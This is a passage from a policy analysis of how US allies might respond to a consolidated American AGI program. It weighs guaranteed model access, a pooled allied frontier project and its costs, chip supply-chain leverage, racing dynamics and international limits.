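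Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a reason to prioritize votes. If AI improved fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become so powerful that it effectively governed the world. An ally that held only last year's model weights would then have very little power, but a vote on the project's goals might still give it some influence. Forethought presents this scenario as a possibility to prepare for, not a forecast. Votes also need a means of enforcement, as Britain found after 1943, so Forethought's design adds kill switches and divided weights. Even in the fast scenario, an ally would need some physical control over the program.

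In the slower scenario, the most convincing protection would be the weights of each new model, delivered soon after release and installed on chips in the ally's country. The ally would also want some of its own engineers to work on training, so that it could start a program if the deliveries stopped. That ability would give Washington a reason to keep its word. But what the engineers learned would also be the information Washington least wanted to share, since it would help a partner become a competitor. The United States solved a similar problem in the 1958 nuclear agreement by sharing designs only with an ally that could already build the weapon.

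Sending weights to eight countries would also give spies eight more places to steal them from. Belfield's licensed operators, with inspectors to watch for copying, would reduce that risk but not remove it. Washington might prefer a weaker guarantee, such as a law that requires it to give two years' notice before cutting off a member. That might satisfy Japan, which mainly wants its companies to be able to plan. It probably wouldn't satisfy France, which would expect a later Congress to repeal the law, or South Korea, which is responding to the models' capabilities as well as to the risk of losing access to them.

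As a first step, which would not require a merger or a treaty, the Commerce Department could promise by regulation not to apply another order like the one in June to users in Pax Silica countries. A later administration could withdraw the promise, but it would have to do so publicly, which would give allies some warning. In June, though, American officials showed no interest in exempting allies.

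## A joint allied program without the United States

No single ally looks able to match a consolidated US program. Mistral's research budget is about €1 billion a year, and Japan and South Korea are aiming below the American frontier. Any new Western competitor that emerged in response to an American monopoly would probably be a joint project that pooled money, chipmaking, researchers and electricity from several allies. Several people have proposed one, but a version that could compete at the frontier would cost about twenty times what allied governments have promised so far.

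### Plans for pooling allied resources

Belfield treats a project without the United States as the second-best option for allies that Washington shuts out. The project would pool their chipmaking, researchers and cheap electricity. The allies would stop supplying these resources to the American program, slowing it relative to China's even if the allied project never caught up. When Belfield was writing in September 2024, the European Commission was reportedly considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years. Belfield thought this funding could form the core of the project.

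Belfield's main doubt is about defense. If Washington threatened to stop protecting Japan and South Korea, they would have to arm themselves or rely on Britain and France, and Belfield finds both hard to believe. The project may therefore be most useful as a threat that persuades Washington to let allies into the US program.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which the Paris Peace Forum published in November 2025, is more optimistic. By its figures, the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. It still concludes that mid-sized economies could probably produce frontier models within a few years by coordinating their existing and planned compute, though keeping up would probably take significantly more investment. That qualification is a large one because developers now replace their best models within months.

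An article in the Taipei Times (2025) called for an "Airbus for AI", a public-private laboratory that would train open-source base models and give them away. Allied companies and universities could build on the models without fear of losing access. But the laboratory would have little to sell, so taxpayers would have to pay for each new generation. The US program could also use the models.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes "modular sovereignty", a plan to pool work that needs scale, such as large training runs, compute and testing, and leave applications to national governments and companies. The plan concentrates on AI for power grids, hospitals, railways and factories, where buyers care who controls a system as well as what it costs, and does not try to match the American frontier. A few governments and firms would start with a joint project built around Japan's Noetra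 and promise to buy its products. Members would get rights in proportion to their contributions, and large spending decisions would require a supermajority.

Public purchasing is the most practical part of the plan. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, so 1 percent of that would be twice the public money planned for the EU's gigafactories. Brookings estimates that the plan would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but concedes that the most plausible European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. For that price, allies would get better industrial AI and some bargaining power, but not a competitor strong enough to speed up an American frontier program.

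### Canada and Cohere

Canada has gone furthest in linking its own developer to European partners. In April 2026, Toronto's Cohere announced plans to merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha. The Schwarz Group, the retailer that owns Lidl, promised €500 million in financing, according to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). The Canadian and German governments backed the deal, and the combined company will keep Cohere's name and a Canadian headquarters (Hemmadi, 2026).

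On October 29, Mark Carney's government agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion ($1.14 billion) in Cohere. According to Dina's *‘Frontier fatalism’* (2026), the company was raising as much as C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion, and Nvidia was among the other investors. At that valuation, Canada's full investment would buy about 4.5 percent of Cohere, far too little to control it. Canada relies instead on the conditions in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). Cohere must keep its headquarters and incorporation in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there and commit at least C$1.7 billion to Canadian compute by 2030. The government will pay in stages and check progress.

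The next day, Canada joined EuroHPC, the European supercomputing body running the gigafactory tender. Canadian researchers and businesses can now apply to use Jupiter, a German supercomputer (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). Canada is also planning its own C$890 million public supercomputer, which it may connect to the European network. In their *Joint Statement* (2026), Canada and the EU promise joint work on sovereign cloud services, compute, data and models, but don't commit to training a frontier model together.

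Cohere wasn't built to do that either. It has concentrated on smaller models customized for businesses, according to BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric*. The government expects its money to pay for much more advanced models. Cohere's promised spending in Canada would pay for about 24 megawatts of AI compute, if a gigawatt costs $50 billion over five years, as Arthur Mensch estimates. That is more than twice what Mistral used to train Large 4, but tiny by American standards.

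Canada's conditions could also hinder a larger project. If allied governments wanted to merge Cohere, Mistral and others into one developer, Canada would have to give up the promises it had just paid for, and France would probably object to merging Mistral for similar reasons.

### Leicht's price for a real rival

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks supporters of a joint project avoid saying what it would require. *The Moonshot* (2026), which he wrote within days of the June order on Claude, estimates that a project able to reach the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years.

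More than half of that, $275 billion to $300 billion, would buy about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips or their equivalent and the data centers to house them, which together would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts. Leicht admits to not being an expert on chips or data centers and claims only that the estimate is the right order of magnitude, but Mensch's figure per gigawatt gives nearly the same amount.

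Staff would cost about $65 billion. The project would need about 3,000 technical staff, around 150 senior researchers on $5 million to $8 million a year, and a few founders with guaranteed packages in the hundreds of millions. They would want cash because they would be giving up shares in American developers that might soon be worth far more.

The rest of the budget includes $25 billion to buy existing allied developers, $25 billion for compute until the new data centers open, and $13 billion for electricity and the grid. The acquisition figure is already too low. Since June, investors have valued Mistral at about $24 billion and Cohere at about $25 billion, so those two alone would cost nearly $50 billion.

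Leicht also sets aside $80 billion for what the essay calls bribes. As data centers spread and AI threatened more jobs, voters would become less willing to pay for a technology that frightened them. Governments would have to subsidize electricity, compensate people who lost out and pay the regions that hosted the data centers. Other plans leave this spending out, and it is the hardest part of the budget to check. Governments spent far more to protect households during the pandemic and the 2022 energy crisis, but voters could see those emergencies.

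American pressure would begin before the project had a model. Washington could offer one member large data center investments and an exemption from export controls if it left, and Leicht suggests Britain as the obvious target. Britain, Japan and South Korea seem unlikely to join reliably because they depend on the United States. That leaves the EU, Canada and Australia as founders. To stay together, they would have to make most of their contributions of money, staff and infrastructure impossible for a departing member to take back.

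It's hard to say whether Leicht supports or opposes the project. Leicht invites some readers to treat the essay as a plan and others to treat it as proof that the project could never work, and ends by calling the project very unlikely. Reed, introducing a later interview, says Leicht wants middle powers to band together and build frontier models. Leicht criticizes half measures much more clearly, arguing that a project that aimed for the frontier but stopped well short of it would have spent the money for little strategic benefit.

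### What allies have promised

The table adds up the main public commitments of allied governments in 2026. It counts every "up to" pledge as if the government had paid the full amount, excludes private money, and uses the exchange rates in the announcements or recent reporting.

| Government | Program | Public money |
|---|---|---|
| EU and member states | Gigafactories | $11.7 billion |
| Japan | Noetra, over five years | $6.3 billion |
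| South Korea | Model competition and frontier program | $3.9 billion |
| Canada | Cohere stake and public supercomputer | $1.8 billion |
| France | AI package of June 2026 | $0.8 billion |
| Britain | Sovereign AI fund | $0.7 billion |
| Total | | About $25 billion |

The total is 5 percent of Leicht's price. It is also a high estimate, since only about €1 billion of the EU's gigafactory money was firmly committed in July. If national governments only matched that €1 billion, the total would fall to about $16 billion. Hardly any of the money is for a joint frontier developer, and Japan and South Korea, which account for about 40 percent of the original total, might not join one.

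Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will together spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Brookings. At that rate, they spend $25 billion in less than two weeks. A rival project could manage with far less if it only trained models and supplied a few governments, because much of the companies' compute serves paying customers around the world. Leicht's figure works out to $125 billion a year, about 18 percent of what the five companies spend.

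That would be roughly half a percent of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia, slightly above the 0.4 percent of US output that Chessen and Martell give for the Manhattan Project. The founders could afford it, but it would be more than half the EU's annual budget, and every member state must agree to raise the seven-year limits on that budget.

Consolidation would probably raise the price of a competitive allied program. Leicht's estimate covers about as much compute as one major American developer had scheduled in June. A US program that merged several developers would have the compute of all of them and could use less of it to compete for customers. Its models wouldn't improve in proportion to the extra compute, but it could run many more experiments at once. An allied program with Leicht's budget might match OpenAI or Anthropic as they were before the merger and still be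 well behind the US program.

### What each side could withhold

Money alone would not be enough for a joint allied program, because the program would have to buy its chips from an American company. But those chips can't be made without machines, memory and materials that allies supply. The timings in this table are rough estimates.

| What is at stake | Who controls it | When the other side would feel its loss | Main cost of withholding it |
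|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | United States | As soon as the project tried to expand | Nvidia loses a large customer |
| American cloud services and models | United States | Within hours | US companies lose foreign customers, perhaps for good |
| ASML's lithography machines | Netherlands | After a year or more, or sooner if ASML stopped servicing old ones | Fewer advanced chips for everyone, including allies |
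| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, mainly | Within months | Samsung and SK Hynix lose their best market |
| Chipmaking chemicals and wafers | Japan, mainly | Within months | Japanese suppliers lose sales and a reputation for reliability |

Washington could start by refusing licenses for Nvidia's chips. The project could keep using the chips it already had, but an embargo after the first 100,000 would leave it with about 3 percent of what Leicht thinks it needs. It couldn't easily switch to a European design, because US rules cover some goods made abroad with American technology, and the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most advanced chips, uses American equipment. Washington could also delay allied orders for years without announcing an embargo, by giving the US program's orders priority under the Defense Production Act.

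Cutting off cloud services would do much more damage. Hospitals and tax offices across Europe would lose systems that have nothing to do with frontier AI. A cutoff would also ruin the European business of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so Washington would probably try almost everything else first. Brookings lists milder options, including license conditions on chips, tighter rules on how customers may use American clouds, pressure through defense ties, and import restrictions justified on national-security grounds.

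The allies' best-known source of leverage is ASML, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. But chipmakers already own many of these machines and keep them for years. If the Dutch government stopped new deliveries, the US program's chip supply would fall below plan in a year or two, but not below today's level. Washington could retaliate by cutting off essential parts that ASML gets from the United States, including light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego. Stopping deliveries could also hurt the allied project, because many of ASML's machines go to TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips for both the allied and US programs.

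Restricting memory exports would work faster. Every advanced AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, and two of the three companies that make it, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean. The third, Micron, is American but couldn't quickly replace them. Japan has similar power over the light-sensitive chemicals that chip factories use. However, even a fast-acting restriction may achieve little. In July 2019 Japan tightened licensing on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Their factories kept running because Japan kept approving shipments and the companies found some substitutes. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

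The countries that Leicht expects to found the program would have the slower-acting part of this leverage. The Netherlands controls the machines, which would take longest to matter, while South Korea and Japan control the inputs that would matter soonest. South Korea and Japan are also the two allies that most need American protection.

Leicht still thinks a threat might work because the allies would ask only that Nvidia be allowed to keep selling. Nvidia depends on allied suppliers and wants many customers, so it would lobby for the sales. Consolidation might give it more reason to do so, since a single American buyer could bargain down its prices. Brookings opposes using supply chains as a weapon at all, arguing that it would provoke the confrontation middle powers should avoid. That advice is sound for a plan built around factory robots, which Washington has little reason to stop, but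 a project that openly aimed at the frontier would probably need the threat.

If the allies carried out their threat and both sides withheld everything, the US program would keep its installed chips and grow more slowly, while the allied project would have few installed chips and barely grow. China would gain on both. The threat could therefore deter Washington from cutting off chips, but if it failed, the allies would be the first to want a settlement.

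### How long it would take

Leicht expects that a program with enough chips could train a model a few months behind the frontier within months of its first clusters coming online, and a frontier model perhaps two years after launch. If governments agreed on funding by mid-2027, which would be very fast, the frontier model would arrive in mid-2029.

Recent public projects have moved more slowly. The EU announced its gigafactories in February 2025, and Brookings expects the first to start operating around mid-2028. Noetra's cluster should take about two and a half years from the first public plan to its opening. If a joint project took as long as the gigafactories, an agreement in mid-2027 would produce a working cluster around the end of 2030.

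Aschenbrenner expected a US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and in the *AI 2027* scenario AI systems take over most AI research during 2027. If either forecast is roughly right, the allied project would still be under construction when the American program's own models began to speed up its research, and the allies would fall further behind as they built. Slower progress would give the allies more time but make voters less willing to spend $500 billion.

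Consolidation would worsen an existing weakness in Leicht's schedule, its reliance on rented AI agents. Most of the work at a frontier developer now involves agents that write and test code, and Leicht budgets $3 billion to rent them until the project has good ones of its own. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models to develop competing ones, so Leicht hopes that OpenAI might sell instead. A consolidated program would leave no second American seller, so the project would have to rely on Chinese open-weight models or on models from Mistral and Cohere. It would start with a slower workforce as well as fewer chips.

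Researchers who move between companies take techniques with them, which Leicht calls "somewhat legal industrial espionage". If an American program dismissed its foreign staff, hundreds of such researchers would become available to the allies at once. But if the program divided its work into secret compartments, those who left later would know less, so the allies would have to recruit in the first months.

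### When a rival would restore racing pressure

The safety case for consolidation depends on whether the US program could wait without losing its lead. A rival threatens that lead when its lag is shorter than the delay the program is considering. If the program took three months to test a model, a competitor two months behind would overtake it, but one a year behind would still be nine months behind when testing ended and would give the program no reason to hurry.

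Routine tests take weeks or months, so an allied rival would have to be very close behind the US program to affect them. But Hadshar and Davidson's argument about an American lead concerns a longer slowdown at the most dangerous stage of development. The more caution people expect from a single project, the further behind a rival can be and still undermine that caution. If the US program paused for two years to work out how to control its models, for example, a project 18 months behind could catch up before the pause ended.

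China is currently a closer competitor to the United States than the allies are. In the autumn tests by Artificial Analysis, the best Chinese model scored about halfway between Mistral's best model and the leading American one. A US program would set its pace by its closest competitor, so an allied program would add almost no pressure until it passed the Chinese developers.

If Washington and Beijing agreed to slow down, the allied project would become the closest competitor outside the agreement, and both governments would have a reason to stop it or bring it in. This may be the most important circumstance in which an allied rival could restore racing pressure, and the rival wouldn't have to reach the frontier first.

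Open weights would shorten the gap at the start. A new allied developer could download the best Chinese model on its first day and match what the Chinese had when they released it. It would still have to learn how to train a successor. CII started from an American computer design and never managed to develop a successor independently. Secrecy in the United States could lengthen the gap. Developers can train their models on the answers of a competitor's model only if they can use that model, and a closed program might not give any foreigner access.

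Stolen American weights would help a joint allied program catch up much sooner, provided the allies had enough compute to run them. The stolen model could also write code for the program's researchers, which would help them build the next model. An allied government seems unlikely to order the theft, because it would lose intelligence and defense cooperation if Washington found out. A theft by China is more plausible, and if somebody then published the weights, the allies could download them. A US program would then have a good reason to speed up, mostly because of China.

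Fear of a rival could affect US decisions even if the rival lagged badly. Belfield points to the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when American officials wrongly believed the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. Secrecy kept outsiders from correcting the estimates, and the United States built more weapons because of them. Officials running a classified AI program could make the same mistake about a foreign competitor.

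That mistake would be harder to make about an ally, because Nvidia would know how many chips the project had bought and many of the project's researchers would have worked in California. Leicht expects Americans to dismiss the project at first and worry about it only once it began to succeed, when intelligence agencies might object to powerful models spreading abroad. Even then, Washington could slow the project down by stopping chip exports or buying off a member. It can't use such measures nearly as easily against China, so it has less need to race an ally than to race China.

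The allied project might be in more of a hurry than the American one. If it had spent hundreds of billions of dollars and was still behind, it would be under pressure to release something, and governments that had promised voters results would not welcome a six-month delay for tests. None of the large items in Leicht's budget is specifically for safety work. Members could insist on tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute could run them if Britain joined. But a new frontier developer in a hurry would be a risk even if the Americans didn't speed up.

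### Chinese open-weight models as a substitute

Allies could spend far less by relying on open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. Brookings accepts that these models weaken the commercial case for spending heavily on another general-purpose model, and would keep them as a fallback in case Washington restricts access. The fallback would let ministries keep using AI if an American order cut off their access to US models, without adding a competitor at the frontier.

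Some buyers would refuse Chinese models. Regulators and insurers may not want one to control a power grid at any price, and South Korea disqualified Naver merely for using Chinese components in its national model. A copy might contain flaws that its new owner couldn't find. The Chinese developers could also stop publishing weights, or their government could make them stop, and the allies' model would then slowly go out of date.

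Allied governments could reduce the risk from losing access to American models by training their own, as Motif has done in South Korea and Mistral in France. Neither company's models are as good as the American ones, but an ally would mainly want them for the period after the United States cut off access.

Leicht doubts that second-best models would help allies. An ally might as well import the best models if Washington allows it. If Washington withholds them, and wealth and security depend on having them, an ally with a weaker model still loses out. Chatham House comes to a similar view on imports for many middle powers, which it thinks would do best to align fully with the United States or China in exchange for guaranteed access and lower costs.

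But the June order fits neither of Leicht's cases, because Washington cut off two models and restored access after 18 days. A model somewhat behind the frontier would have been enough during that time for a hospital that had moved its work to Claude. Leicht grants that such models give buyers secure access for some uses and slightly weaken American leverage. For an ally that expects interruptions, those benefits may justify spending the roughly $15 million that Kan and colleagues estimate for Motif 3's compute, or even a few billion. But such models wouldn't protect the ally from a US program that kept a decisive military advantage to itself.

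### International limits as a substitute

The other option is to persuade the United States and China to accept limits on what they build. A group of AI policy experts who met at the British High Commission in Ottawa thought middle powers should work together on safety rules, perhaps with Canada in the lead. Privately, some feared that the United States wasn't acting in good faith, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*.

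Domestic law gives these countries limited power over frontier AI development. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a place with no frontier developer, which can therefore set conditions on how companies deploy models there but not on how they create them. It also reports Leicht's view that attempts to restrain frontier developers this way were always marginal and have become counterproductive. Such rules wouldn't apply to the best models of a US program that kept them for government use, because it wouldn't offer them for sale.

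*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would halt progress toward superintelligence. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council and would do much of the checking for compliance. Other countries could join the council if they had significant power or "specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would have a good claim because of their place in the chip supply chain, while Canada and Australia would have a weaker one. This suggests that an ally outside the supply chain would need support from countries in it.

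*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes developers that want to slow down, or claim to, but can't because others would overtake them. As one remedy, it considers a single global project that would balance development against safety research. Allies would then belong to the only frontier program instead of being excluded from it. But the project would require extraordinary cooperation and could become more powerful than any one of the countries that created it.

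Allies could try to use the chip supply chain to get such an agreement. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would restrict advanced chips to countries that accepted inspections and regulated their developers. A registry would track each chip, and later chips might be unable to start a large training run until every party had approved it with a cryptographic key. Belfield imagines the United States as one of the countries enforcing these rules. To apply them to an American program, the allies would have to withhold chipmaking machines and memory from Washington, which would be difficult.

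The allies would also have to choose what to ask for. The Netherlands can threaten to stop ASML's deliveries to make Washington sell chips to an allied project, accept inspections, or guarantee access to American models. The threat would be less believable if it came with all three demands at once. An ally racing to build its own frontier model would also have trouble arguing that everyone should stop.

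Limits on both superpowers would reduce racing more than merging only the American developers, because they would cover the Chinese competitors that now matter most. But such limits need the consent of two governments that allies can influence only slightly. Burnham's Manchester Compact would require less, and it would not limit the size or speed of a US program. Even if Britain got the compact signed, it would still face the same choice over DeepMind.
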